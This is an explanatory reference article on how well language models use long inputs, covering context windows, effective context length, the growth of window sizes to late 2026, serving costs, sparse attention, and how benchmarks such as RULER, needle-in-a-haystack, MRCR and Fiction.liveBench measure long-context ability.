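# Is AI's ability to use long inputs growing faster than the context window, and how well can benchmarks tell?

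## What is a context window, and what counts as using it well?

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens the model accepts in one request. A token is the unit of text the model reads, such as a short word, a piece of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word, or roughly four characters by the rule of thumb in *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026). The token count for the same text varies between models because developers use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. For this reason, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) varies input length in characters.

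A novel of 75,000 words comes to about 100,000 tokens. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, put *The Great Gatsby* at about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* at about 753,000. Either book fits in the 1.05-million-token window of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only *The Great Gatsby* fits in the 200,000-token window of Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5. The document shares the window with the developer's instructions, any earlier conversation and often the reply. Limited memory on the computer running the model can reduce the usable window further. When Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, first tried to run the open model Qwen3-32B with room for 32,000 tokens, there was enough memory for only about 12,200.

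Most language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes a list of numbers, called the query, and compares it with a similar list, called the key, for every earlier token. It converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, then mixes information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. Information from a name can thus pass directly to a pronoun 50,000 tokens later. The model repeats this process through many layers, and a position encoding built into the scores lets it account for how far apart two tokens are. These comparisons cost money. Belcak and colleagues found that, on three open models, a generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

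A model may accept more text than it can use well. Its effective context length is the input length up to which it still performs a given task to a stated standard. The task also has a length, which is the amount of text that has to be in view at once. Someone who wants the notice period in a 300,000-token bundle of contracts needs only one clause, provided something can locate it. Someone who wants to know whether any two clauses conflict may need the whole bundle. Even then, Belcak and colleagues point out that the model can keep a long input as a file and read selected parts, rather than read everything in a single request. The contexts they call short commonly stop at 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. So a larger window doesn't help with a task that already fits, and a model with a short effective length can sometimes still complete a long task.

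### Why a model can accept text that it uses badly

A model can still compute attention between tokens at distances that were rare in its training data. The usual position encoding, rotary position embedding (RoPE), can produce a value for any distance, so the model returns an answer whether or not training prepared it to handle that distance.

Training prepares models far better for short distances between tokens than for long ones, because short distances occur more often. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that in a text of *L* tokens, a distance of *i* between two tokens occurs *L* − *i* times. With 2,048 tokens, a distance of 1 occurs 2,047 times and a distance of 2,047 occurs once. Long distances are even rarer in real collections of text because many documents are short. In SlimPajama, a public training collection, distances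 of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of the total at a training length of 2,048.

To see whether this mattered, An and colleagues trained two small models from scratch, one on pieces of about 2,000 tokens and one on pieces of about 4,000. They then measured each model's effective length, the longest input in which it could find at least two of four needles (passages hidden in the input). The model trained on longer pieces reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But when each model reached an effective length of 1,280, that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in its training, which suggests that how often a model trains on a distance matters more than the nominal training length. The team also developed a method that replaces rarely trained distances with familiar ones while the model is running. It raised four-needle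 scores by an average of 18 points across seven open models without further training, which supports the same explanation. These were small or older models on a simple search, so the effects may differ in size for the leading models of 2026. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, adds limits in the position encoding and the attention computation to the list of causes.

Extra text also competes for attention, since attention weights always add up to 1. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, describe this with a deliberately crude model. If a language model cannot distinguish a relevant passage of *s* tokens from the rest of an *L*-token input, the passage receives a share *s*/*L* of the attention. The chance of answering a question that requires *k* successful steps is then proportional to (*s*/*L*)^*k*. Lengthening the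 input from 256 to 2,048 tokens while keeping the same 256-token excerpt cuts the share to an eighth and, for a two-step question, cuts (*s*/*L*)^*k* to a sixty-fourth.

Measured accuracy fell much less than the formula predicted. On SQuAD, whose answers lie in a single passage, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 went from 63.5% to 57.0%, and on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several passages, it went from 57.5% to 30.5%. The model evidently has some ability to locate relevant text, and the formula predicted only the ordering correctly. Part of the HotpotQA drop may come from disrupted guesses, because a 256-token excerpt chosen to contain the answer may leave out another passage that the question requires.

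Finding the needle is harder when the surrounding text contains distractors, which are passages that resemble the needle and can be mistaken for it, than when the text is unrelated filler. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *RULER* that adding distractors steadily lowered the accuracy of the open model Yi-34B. When the whole input consisted of distractors, accuracy fell by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens.

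How well a model uses information also depends on where it appears in the input. The classic experiment is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the answer was at the very start or end, and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With the answer in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, it could do worse than with none. A version of the same model with a window four times as large gave almost identical results on inputs that fitted both, so the larger window let it accept more text but didn't improve its use of text that already fitted.

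Those models are long obsolete, and their lower accuracy on information in the middle of an input was partly due to training. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that depended on short segments within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, which removed much of the loss in the middle. Small open models still have trouble. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on a hard needle test at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Adjusting the position encoding to suit the question raised those scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but accuracy still fell steeply at the longer length.

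### From a curve to a single number

A curve is a natural way to show how well a model uses long inputs, with input length on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. An effective context length is one point on that curve, and it depends on the choice of task and cut-off.

Verma shows that effective length depends heavily on the task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was tested on three tasks at the same lengths, with 30 trials each. At 28,000 tokens, it retrieved four planted strings in all 30 trials and identified the most common words in 27. When it had to follow a variable through six dependent steps, it succeeded 30 times at 2,000 tokens, 9 times at 16,000 and 10 times at 28,000. With a cut-off of 85%, the effective length is at least 28,000 tokens for the first two tasks and between 2,000 and 16,000 for the third. Verma leaves the third as a range, which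 is appropriate because there is no usable measurement between those two lengths.

The curve may not fall smoothly either. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), two Qwen3 models did worse at 4,000 tokens than at 8,000. A curve of that shape can fall below a cut-off, rise above it and fall below it again. The curve also depends on settings such as how long the model is allowed to reason. In *CL-bench* (2026), every tested model lost accuracy as the context grew, but longer reasoning helped more on long contexts than on short ones.

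As for the cut-off, researchers have not agreed on one.

- Hsieh and colleagues use a fixed score. RULER averages 13 synthetic tasks, and a model's effective length is the longest tested length at which its average exceeds 85.6%. That figure is simply what an older model, Llama 2 7B, scored at 4,000 tokens.
- Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, use a relative score. Their test removes the shared wording that lets a model match question to needle, and a model passes at a given length if it keeps 85% of its own score on short inputs.
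- Paulsen (2025), in *Context Is What You Need*, defines a "maximum effective context window" as the largest token count, for a given type of problem, before performance begins to degrade measurably. There is no fixed percentage.

Other sources define the limit differently. *Needle Threading* (2024) bases its single-needle figure on the position where retrieval fails soonest, so a model that retrieves well at both ends of the input but poorly in the middle is scored on the middle. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) sets the limit where the loss of quality becomes unacceptable, which leaves the user to decide the number. The research group Epoch AI, which estimated in 2025 how fast this ability was growing, uses the input length at which a model's fitted accuracy falls to 80%.

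An invented model makes the differences concrete. Suppose it has a window of 1 million tokens and the following accuracy on some test (K stands for thousand):

| Input length | 1K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 91% | 88% | 86% | 81% | 79% | 70% | 58% | 45% |

| Rule | Cut-off for this model | Effective length |
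|---|---|---|
| No measurable drop (Paulsen), 1,000 questions per length | first statistically clear fall from 92% | 8K |
| No measurable drop, 100 questions per length | first statistically clear fall from 92% | 32K |
| Fixed score (Hsieh and colleagues) | 85.6% | 32K |
| Fixed 80%, reading between the tested lengths | 80% | about 90K |
| Share of own short-input score (Modarressi and colleagues) | 85% of 92%, or 78.2% | 128K |
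| Half the answers right | 50% | 512K |

The same model on the same test can have an effective length of 8,000 tokens or 512,000, depending on how it is calculated, and both figures can be correct. The first two rows differ only in the number of questions asked. Both compare each score with the one at 1K, using an ordinary 95% significance test. A drop from 92% to 88% is significant with 1,000 questions but not with 100. This makes Paulsen's definition an awkward measure of what a model can do, because asking more questions tends to produce a shorter effective length.

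Paulsen's lengths are also short because a longer input can make the task itself harder. The test data are lines such as "Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons", and one of the four tasks is to add up every number in the list, so each extra line is another number to add. Most models in the study degraded severely by 1,000 tokens on at least some tasks. Paulsen attributes this to the length of the input, but the adding task doesn't separate length from difficulty. Dhara and Sheth avoided this problem by keeping the question and the excerpt the same and adding only unrelated text.

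A fixed cut-off suits someone who needs a certain reliability, whatever the reason a model falls short. A relative cut-off isolates the effect of length, but makes models that do poorly even on short inputs look better than they are. LWM, an open model with a claimed window of 1 million tokens, scores 82.3% on RULER at 4,000 tokens, the shortest length tested. That is below the fixed cut-off, so by that rule LWM has no effective length within the tested range. But its score declines slowly as inputs get longer, so the relative 85% rule, with the 4,000-token score as the base, gives it an effective length of 16,000 tokens (this reference's own calculation from the same published scores).

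Changing the task can matter even more. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER and 2,000 on NoLiMa. The gap comes from the tasks rather than the tests' different cut-offs, since applying the 85% rule to the model's RULER scores still gives 64,000 (again this reference's own calculation).

Reading a length off a curve also affects measurements of growth, because where the curve is nearly flat, a tiny change in accuracy causes a large change in the length. If the invented model answered one more question in every hundred correctly at 128K, its score there would rise from 79% to 80%, and its 80% length would jump from about 90,000 tokens to 128,000.

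## How fast have context windows grown?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. That growth has since stopped or nearly stopped. In December 2026, the longest window that was clearly on sale to the public was 10 million tokens, the same as in April 2025, and the leading general-purpose models accepted about 1 million.

### The 30-fold estimate

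Epoch AI collected the context window sizes of 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025. The sizes came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, and the release dates came from Epoch AI's own database. To follow the longest windows rather than the average, Epoch AI fitted its trend only to models whose windows were among the ten longest at release. The published table marks 38 such models.

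Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that windows grow by the same factor every year. If the base-10 logarithm rises by *b* a year, that factor is 10^*b*, so 30-fold annual growth corresponds to *b* = 1.48. Refitting the line to the 38 models in the published table gives *b* = 1.41, or about 26-fold a year (this reference's own calculation), so the 30 is probably rounded.

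The line's R² is 0.76, so release date accounts for 76% of the variation in the logarithm of window length among those models. The remaining variation is still large. In February 2024, Mistral Large came out with a window of 32,000 tokens and Claude 3 Opus with 200,000, and both made the top ten.

Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It drew models at random from its list, allowing repeats, and refitted the line, repeating the process 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the resulting rates ran from 10-fold to 50-fold a year, equivalent to windows doubling every 3.6 months at the slow end and every 2.1 months at the fast end. A bootstrap shows how much the rate depends on which models happened to be on the list. It can't show whether the growth will continue, and it doesn't correct for the top-ten rule, which includes almost every early model because there were few others to outrank.

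### The record holders

A simpler check is to track only the record for the longest context window. The table below shows that record, based on Epoch AI's data, but leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash, which held it for one day with 1 million tokens.

| Release | Model | Developer | Window (tokens) | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 (longer version) | OpenAI | 32,000 | – |
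| July 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | 100,000 | 3.1 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | Anthropic | 200,000 | 2 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 2,000,000 | 10 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 10,000,000 | 5 |

From GPT-4 to Llama 4 Scout, the record rose about 312-fold in 1.81 years, or about 24-fold a year (312^(1/1.81)). Starting four weeks later, with Claude 2, gives a 100-fold rise in 1.74 years, or about 14-fold a year. Both rates are this reference's own calculations and lie inside Epoch AI's interval, but a rate calculated from only two models depends heavily on which models are chosen.

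Long context windows also arrived earlier than their release dates suggest. When Google announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, it offered 1 million tokens in a limited preview and reported research results at 10 million, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time (*20 posts tagged “long-context”*). In March 2024, Anthropic announced that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than 1 million tokens, but it launched them with 200,000.

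Epoch AI's own data already show the plateau. From 23 May 2024 onwards, 13 models meet the top-ten rule. Twelve of them have windows between 200,000 and 2 million tokens, with almost no upward trend. The thirteenth is Llama 4 Scout, and without it the record would not have risen in the last year of the series.

### The plateau at 1 million

OpenAI's longest window is hardly larger now than in April 2025, when GPT-4.1 accepted 1,047,576 tokens. It shrank for a while in between, and LLM Stats' *GPT-5.2* lists 400,000 tokens for the flagship model of December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for a model that OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* dates to September 2026. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same figure for that model's successor, released on 17 November.

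Google's context window shrank from 2 million tokens in Gemini 2.0 Pro, in February 2025, to 1 million in Gemini 2.5 Pro a month later. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, also has about 1 million, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026). TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* gives 1 million for the next model down.

Anthropic caught up with other developers in August 2025, when it raised Claude Sonnet 4's context window from 200,000 tokens to 1 million. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* also lists 1 million for Anthropic's November 2026 flagship. The Chinese developer MiniMax settled on the same size for M4, as TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported on 4 December.

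GPT-6 Astra's input and output share one context window, so it accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which leaves 128,000 for output. Gemini 4 Argon can produce up to 1,048,576 tokens of output, but its input, reasoning and output must all fit in one window of about that size.

Flagship models' context windows therefore grew far more slowly than 30-fold a year over the whole period. OpenAI's longest window grew about 33-fold between GPT-4 in June 2023 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's grew tenfold between Claude 2 and Claude Fable 5.2, or about twofold a year (this reference's own calculations).

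Companies that specialise in long inputs offer longer windows. On 2 December 2026 the start-up Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a reasoning model with a window of 4 million tokens, described in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Another start-up, Refiant, began selling a model called Protea in July 2026, in versions with windows of 1 million, 5 million and 10 million tokens. According to SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026), customers don't need approval or have to join a waiting list. The longest version matches Llama 4 Scout's record.

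One product may have passed 10 million tokens. Earlier in 2026, Subquadratic announced its first model with a window of 12 million tokens. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company was launching a paid service with the full window and aimed to reach 50 million by the fourth quarter. The model it released in that quarter accepts 4 million, and it is unclear whether the 12-million-token service went on general sale.

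Longer windows exist in laboratories. In August 2024, the start-up Magic announced in *100M Token Context Windows* that it had trained a model with a 100-million-token context, which it equated to about 750 novels. Refiant has run a prototype at the same length but hasn't decided how to test it or turn it into a product.

None of these cases would restore the earlier growth rate. The record on 5 December 2026 was 10 million tokens, a 312-fold rise since GPT-4. Over 3.48 years, that is growth of about 5.2-fold a year, down from 24-fold. Measured from Claude 2, the rate is about 3.9-fold a year. Counting Subquadratic's 12 million tokens as the record would raise the annual rate since GPT-4 to 5.5-fold, and counting the 100-million-token prototypes would raise it to only about 10-fold (this reference's own calculations).

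If the 30-fold annual trend had continued, Llama 4 Scout's 10-million-token window would have grown to about 2.9 billion tokens in the 20 months to December 2026. At 10-fold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, it would have reached about 465 million.

Llama 4 Scout was well above the trend when it came out, so the fitted line is a fairer starting point. The line refitted to the 38 models stood at about 3.5 million tokens in April 2025. At its slope of 26-fold a year, it would reach nearly 800 million in December 2026, several hundred times what the flagships accept (again this reference's own calculations). Epoch AI presented its 30-fold figure as a description of the two years up to mid-2025, and it fits that period reasonably well, but it did not predict growth over the following year and a half.

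### What a longer input costs

Google and Magic had both run much longer inputs by August 2024, so technical limits can't explain the plateau. Cost is the most obvious reason developers chose 1 million tokens, but this is an inference.

A model has to process the whole input before it writes the first word of a reply. Ordinary attention, also called dense attention, compares every token with every earlier one, so each round of attention over an input of *n* tokens takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or roughly *n*²/2. That is about 5 billion comparisons at 100,000 tokens, 500 billion at 1 million and 50 trillion at 10 million.

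The rest of the model does a fixed amount of work per token, so reading *n* tokens takes a total computation of *an* + *bn*², where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Doubling a short input roughly doubles the computation because the first term dominates, but as inputs get very long the second term takes over, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation.

Memory grows more slowly, in direct proportion to *n*, but it can be the tighter limit. To avoid recalculating the keys of all earlier tokens for each new word, the computer stores them, together with the information that attention mixes in (the values). This store is the KV cache. Magic calculated that with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the cache for a single 100-million-token input would fill 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips, in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cache takes about half a megabyte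 per token. The requirement for one user then works out as follows (this reference's own calculation):

| Input length (tokens) | KV cache | H100 chips filled |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 65 gigabytes | 0.8 |
| 1 million | 510 gigabytes | 6.4 |
| 10 million | 5.1 terabytes | 64 |
| 100 million | 51 terabytes | 638 |

The model itself needs memory on top of this. A leaner design can store less per token, but that storage still grows in proportion to the input. Small models have the same problem. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, released in January 2025, needs at least 320 gigabytes to process 1 million tokens, according to the developer's figures in Willison's notes. Its 14 billion parameters take up less than a tenth of that at the usual two bytes each.

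Some developers pass these costs on through higher prices for long requests. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra. If a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, it doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for the whole request. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72, while the longest possible prompt, 922,000 tokens, costs $18.44, which is 6.8 times the price for 3.4 times the text. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the same two price levels on Amazon's cloud service. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same threshold but a lower starting price of $8.

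Other developers have dropped the surcharge. Anthropic doubled its input price above 200,000 tokens when it extended Claude Sonnet 4's context window to 1 million in August 2025. By March 2026, Willison reported, it charged its standard price across the full million for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Google doubled its input price above 128,000 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and above 200,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but TrustList found no such threshold for Gemini 4 Neon. The first million tokens have evidently become cheaper to serve, or at least easier to cover with an average price.

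Even without a surcharge, long prompts are expensive. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, filling the window costs about $8 per request, and a 10-million-token prompt would cost $80. Reusing the same text costs much less because the provider can cache it between requests. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached text on GPT-6.2 Astra. This discount helps someone who asks fifty questions about the same set of contracts, but not someone who sends fifty different sets.

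### What longer training inputs cost

A model also has to learn to use a long window, and training on long inputs may make it worse at other things. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of books. They used only books of at least 65,536 tokens, so that a longer training window would contain more of the same book rather than several unrelated texts. For each model size, they varied the window from 512 to 32,768 tokens and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

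They then tested the models on short questions with no supporting documents. Scores on general language understanding and multiple-choice knowledge questions rose until the training window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell. The ability to predict ordinary text peaked at about 8,192 tokens. The same pattern appeared at all four sizes. In a control experiment, the team kept the long training sequences but removed the long-range context, and both the early gain and the later loss disappeared. So both effects must come from the information in the longer context rather than the sequence length.

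Their explanation is that a model can predict the next word from what it has stored in its parameters or from the text in front of it. When the answer is often in the text, training puts less pressure on the model to store it. A second experiment supports this. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on specialist questions, each accompanied by eight documents, and varied how many came from the relevant field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test included helpful documents, but worse when it included none or when the documents supported a wrong answer.

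This is good evidence that long training inputs have a drawback besides expense, but it explains little about the plateau. The largest model trained from scratch had 750 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a flagship model's size. The scores also peaked at a few thousand tokens, so if this effect alone determined window sizes, developers would have stopped long before 1 million. Developers can limit the damage by training mostly on short inputs and adding long ones later, which Uzunoglu and colleagues mention as a more efficient way to build long-context ability.

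The comparison also fixed the number of training tokens, not the amount of computation. Long sequences require more computation per token, so with equal computation the long-window models would have been trained on less text and might have done even worse.

### Sparse attention

Developers have responded to the quadratic growth in computation with sparse attention, in which the model compares each token with only a selection of earlier ones. A quick first pass picks out the parts of the input that look relevant, and the full comparison runs on those alone. If each token attends to *k* others, an input of *n* tokens takes about *kn* comparisons instead of *n*²/2. With *k* at 2,048, a million-token input needs about 2 billion comparisons per round instead of 500 billion. But if the first pass has to score every earlier token for each new one, its computation still grows quadratically, even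 if each score takes little computation.

MiniMax used this approach in M3, the predecessor of M4. It released M3 in June 2026 with a window of 1 million tokens. M3 divides the stored keys and values into blocks and selects which blocks to attend to. At 1 million tokens, it needs a twentieth of the computation per token that the company's previous model needed. It also reads the input more than 9 times as fast and writes the reply more than 15 times as fast. In MiniMax's comparisons, sparse attention matched full attention on the vast majority of capabilities.

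SubQ Savant goes further, with a selection step whose computation also grows only in proportion to the input. Subquadratic calculates that dense attention would need 23 times as much computation per attention layer as SubQ Savant at 128,000 tokens, and 575 times as much at 4 million. That ratio grows 25-fold while the input grows about 31-fold, which is close to the proportional growth expected when one method's computation is quadratic and the other's is linear. The saving for the whole model is smaller, because attention is only part of its computation.

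The measured waiting times are consistent with this. Savant takes 10.3 seconds to produce its first token from a 1-million-token input and 45 seconds from a 4-million-token input. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas it would take nearly 16 times as long if dense attention dominated the computation. Subquadratic also reports 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens.

Sparse attention cuts computation more than storage, because a model that may need any part of the input has to store all of it. For M4, MiniMax moved much of the KV cache to solid-state drives, which are slower and cheaper than the memory on AI chips, and kept only frequently used data on the chips. MiniMax used the savings to make a million tokens cheaper and kept the window the same size as M3's.

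Weak demand may be part of the reason. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote in January 2025 that every model seemed to get confused by more than about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, and that very large windows attracted programmers but caused them problems. Current models are much better, but agents can also summarise the earlier steps of a long task, which reduces the need for a larger window. A large window is also of little use if the model handles long inputs badly. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Scout, which has a record window of 10 million tokens, fell to 80% accuracy at an input length of just 464 tokens.

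## What do the two tests behind the estimate measure?

Epoch AI used two tests to estimate how fast models are getting better at using long inputs. In MRCR, a model has to pick one of several similar passages out of a long conversation and copy it. In Fiction.liveBench, it answers questions about stories of several lengths. Both are harder than needle-in-a-haystack, an earlier standard long-input test that leading models had largely mastered by 2025.

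### The needle-in-a-haystack test

The tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated document and asks the model for the fact in it. For example, the sentence might give a door code, and the document might be a collection of business essays. Repeating this with the sentence at different depths and in documents of different lengths shows where in its window a model fails to find the fact. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the test to Greg Kamradt, who published it in 2023.

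Earlier long-context models failed the needle test, according to *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a Stanford comparison of models on long inputs. Newer models rarely do. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported that GPT-4.1 found the needle at every position in inputs of up to 1 million tokens. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Brazilian model, added harder tests such as MRCR because most current models scored above 98% on the needle test. With scores that high, the test is saturated and no longer distinguishes between models.

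A near-perfect score on the needle test shows that a model can retrieve a known sentence from a long document, which in the simplest version of the test contains no distractors. The database company Chroma points out that people often mistake such a score for evidence that the model handles all long inputs equally well. GPT-4.1 passed the needle test at 1 million tokens, but Epoch AI puts its 80% length on the two harder tests at about 2,400 tokens.

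### An MRCR item, step by step

MRCR stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. Co-reference resolution means working out what an expression refers to, in this case one like "the second poem about tapirs".

In OpenAI's public version, each item is a long synthetic conversation in which a user repeatedly asks an assistant for pieces of writing. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical, but each gets a different reply. At the end, the user asks the model to repeat one of those replies, identified by number, with a random code in front of it.

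A tiny invented item with two needles might contain these texts:

| Place | Request | Opening of the text | Relation to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poem about tapirs | "Beneath the fig the tapir sleeps" | Right request, wrong number |
| 2 | Short story about tapirs | "Marta heard something in the reeds" | Wrong form |
| 3 | Poem about frogs | "Green drummer of the pond" | Wrong subject |
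| 4 | Poem about tapirs | "A nose that bends to taste the rain" | The needle |
| 5 | Blog post about rocks | "Granite is patient" | Unrelated |

The final request is to put the code qX7Lm2aRt9 in front of the second poem about tapirs and write nothing else. The correct answer is the code followed by the entire fourth text, word for word. Real items work the same way but can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

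Under the scoring rule Mai and Attia describe, a reply without the code scores 0. Any other reply gets a score between 0 and 1 from SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool for comparing two strings. The score is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters in the reply that the tool matches to the correct text, and *T* is the total number of characters in both.

Suppose the correct poem has 400 characters, not counting the code. A perfect copy scores 800/800, or 1. A copy that stops after 300 characters scores 600/700, or 0.86. A perfect copy followed by a 100-character comment scores 800/900, or 0.89. The wrong poem usually scores low, but not always 0, because two English texts can share strings of letters.

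In *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI calls the average of these scores the mean match ratio. A model with an MRCR score of 80% could have copied four fifths of the items perfectly and scored nothing on the rest, or made small errors in all of them, so the score doesn't show how many items it answered correctly.

The number of needles changes the difficulty. It refers to the number of identical requests, but the model must find only one specific reply. The other replies are distractors, so Epoch AI counts 1, 3 and 7 distractors in the 2-, 4- and 8-needle settings. That count excludes near misses such as the poem about frogs.

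More needles also make lucky guesses less likely. Suppose a model identifies the right reply for a share *k* of the items and, for the rest, picks at random among the *n* replies to the identical requests. Ignoring partial credit, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. To score 80% on average, it must identify the right reply for 60% of items with two needles and 77% with eight (this reference's own calculation).

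Epoch AI used the 2-needle setting because more models had scores for it and the scores were more spread out. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest 80% length in the data, about 877,000 tokens averaged over both tests, but with eight needles it scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. The number of needles still mattered in December 2025. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored nearly 100% with four needles on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, but 77% with eight needles on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens.

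### Several tests called MRCR

Google introduced MRCR in 2024, in its report on Gemini 1.5 and in *Michelangelo*, a Google DeepMind paper by Vodrahalli and colleagues. For Gemini 2.0, Google used an internal version that outside researchers couldn't access, as Mai and Attia point out. OpenAI published its own version in April 2025, including the data, so anyone could run it. Dillon Uzar runs models on MRCR for his website Context Arena, and Epoch AI took its MRCR scores from there.

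Two separate tests are called version 2. OpenAI's v2 keeps the same task but corrects the roughly 5% of items that had wrong reference answers. Epoch AI collected its scores before OpenAI announced this correction in December 2025. If 5% of the items in each setting were faulty and correct replies to them scored zero, a perfect model would have scored 95%, and a model would have needed 84% on the other items to reach 80% overall (this reference's own calculation).

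Google's MRCR-V2 appeared earlier, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on those models. Context Arena now runs this version too, and Uzar (2026) announced in June that he had added Claude Opus 4.8 to its 8-needle results.

Scores can differ even on the same version of a test. Google's figure for 128,000 tokens covers all inputs up to that length, while OpenAI's figure for 256,000 covers only those between 128,000 and 256,000. *TrajLong* (2026), a paper on training models for long inputs, averages the three needle settings. Huang and colleagues use only the 8-needle setting and give no partial credit.

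How much a model may reason before it replies also varies. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a blog post on the leading developers' results, warns against comparing scores from different sources, partly because OpenAI uses its highest reasoning setting. Context Arena avoids some of these problems by testing all models in the same environment.

### What an MRCR score reflects

General knowledge doesn't help a model find the answer in MRCR, and a program can score the answers. The tester can lengthen the conversation without changing the question or the number of identical requests. But a longer conversation is likely to contain more near misses, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of distraction. Because the data are public, models trained since April 2025 may have seen some of the items.

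The task requires little reasoning. OpenAI notes that a model or a person could in theory solve an item in a single read-through. Someone who knew the question in advance would only have to count the poems about tapirs and copy the right one. A language model usually reads the question last, so it has to find the poems in text it has already processed. A model that reasons before replying can first list them in order.

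Mai and Attia call MRCR "a computationally simple task", but the best model in their 2025 comparison scored only 25.6% on conversations of up to about 128,000 words.

Part of the difficulty is that the model must copy text exactly. It can find the right poem and still lose points by changing the punctuation, stopping early or adding an introduction. If it leaves out the code, it scores zero. These errors matter when someone needs an exact quotation, but much less when they only want to know what a contract says about notice periods.

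A low score may also have little to do with long inputs. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 16.1% on 8-needle MRCR-V2, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39.1%. According to a note under the table, Opus ran without extended reasoning and its score includes refusals.

Google lists MRCR-V2 among the tasks it targeted when improving how its models handle long inputs, so some of the gain in their scores may be specific to this kind of task.

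Huang and colleagues found that models that do well on MRCR don't necessarily do well on other tasks. They ranked 26 models on seven kinds of task, using inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The rankings on 8-needle MRCR and on code were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The average over all pairs of tasks was 0.64. The models' code scores were fairly close together, which may partly explain the low correlation.

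### How Fiction.liveBench works

Fiction.liveBench tests whether a model understands a long story. It comes from Fiction.live, a website where writers share and discuss fiction, and its creator goes by kas. The site publishes a leaderboard and a report on the test, and Epoch AI copies the scores to its own benchmarking site.

The test has 36 questions about 30 stories. Each story comes in several versions, ranging from one cut to little more than the key details to the full original. Models take the test separately at each length, and the leaderboard shows their accuracy across all the stories at that length. The longest inputs have 192,000 tokens.

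To answer the questions, a model has to follow the order of events, keep track of what each character knows and infer things the text only implies. Suppose Ana moves a letter from a desk to a safe while Ben is away, and many chapters later Ben comes back for it. If the question is where Ben will look first, the answer is the desk, but a model that merely searches for the latest mention of the letter will answer the safe.

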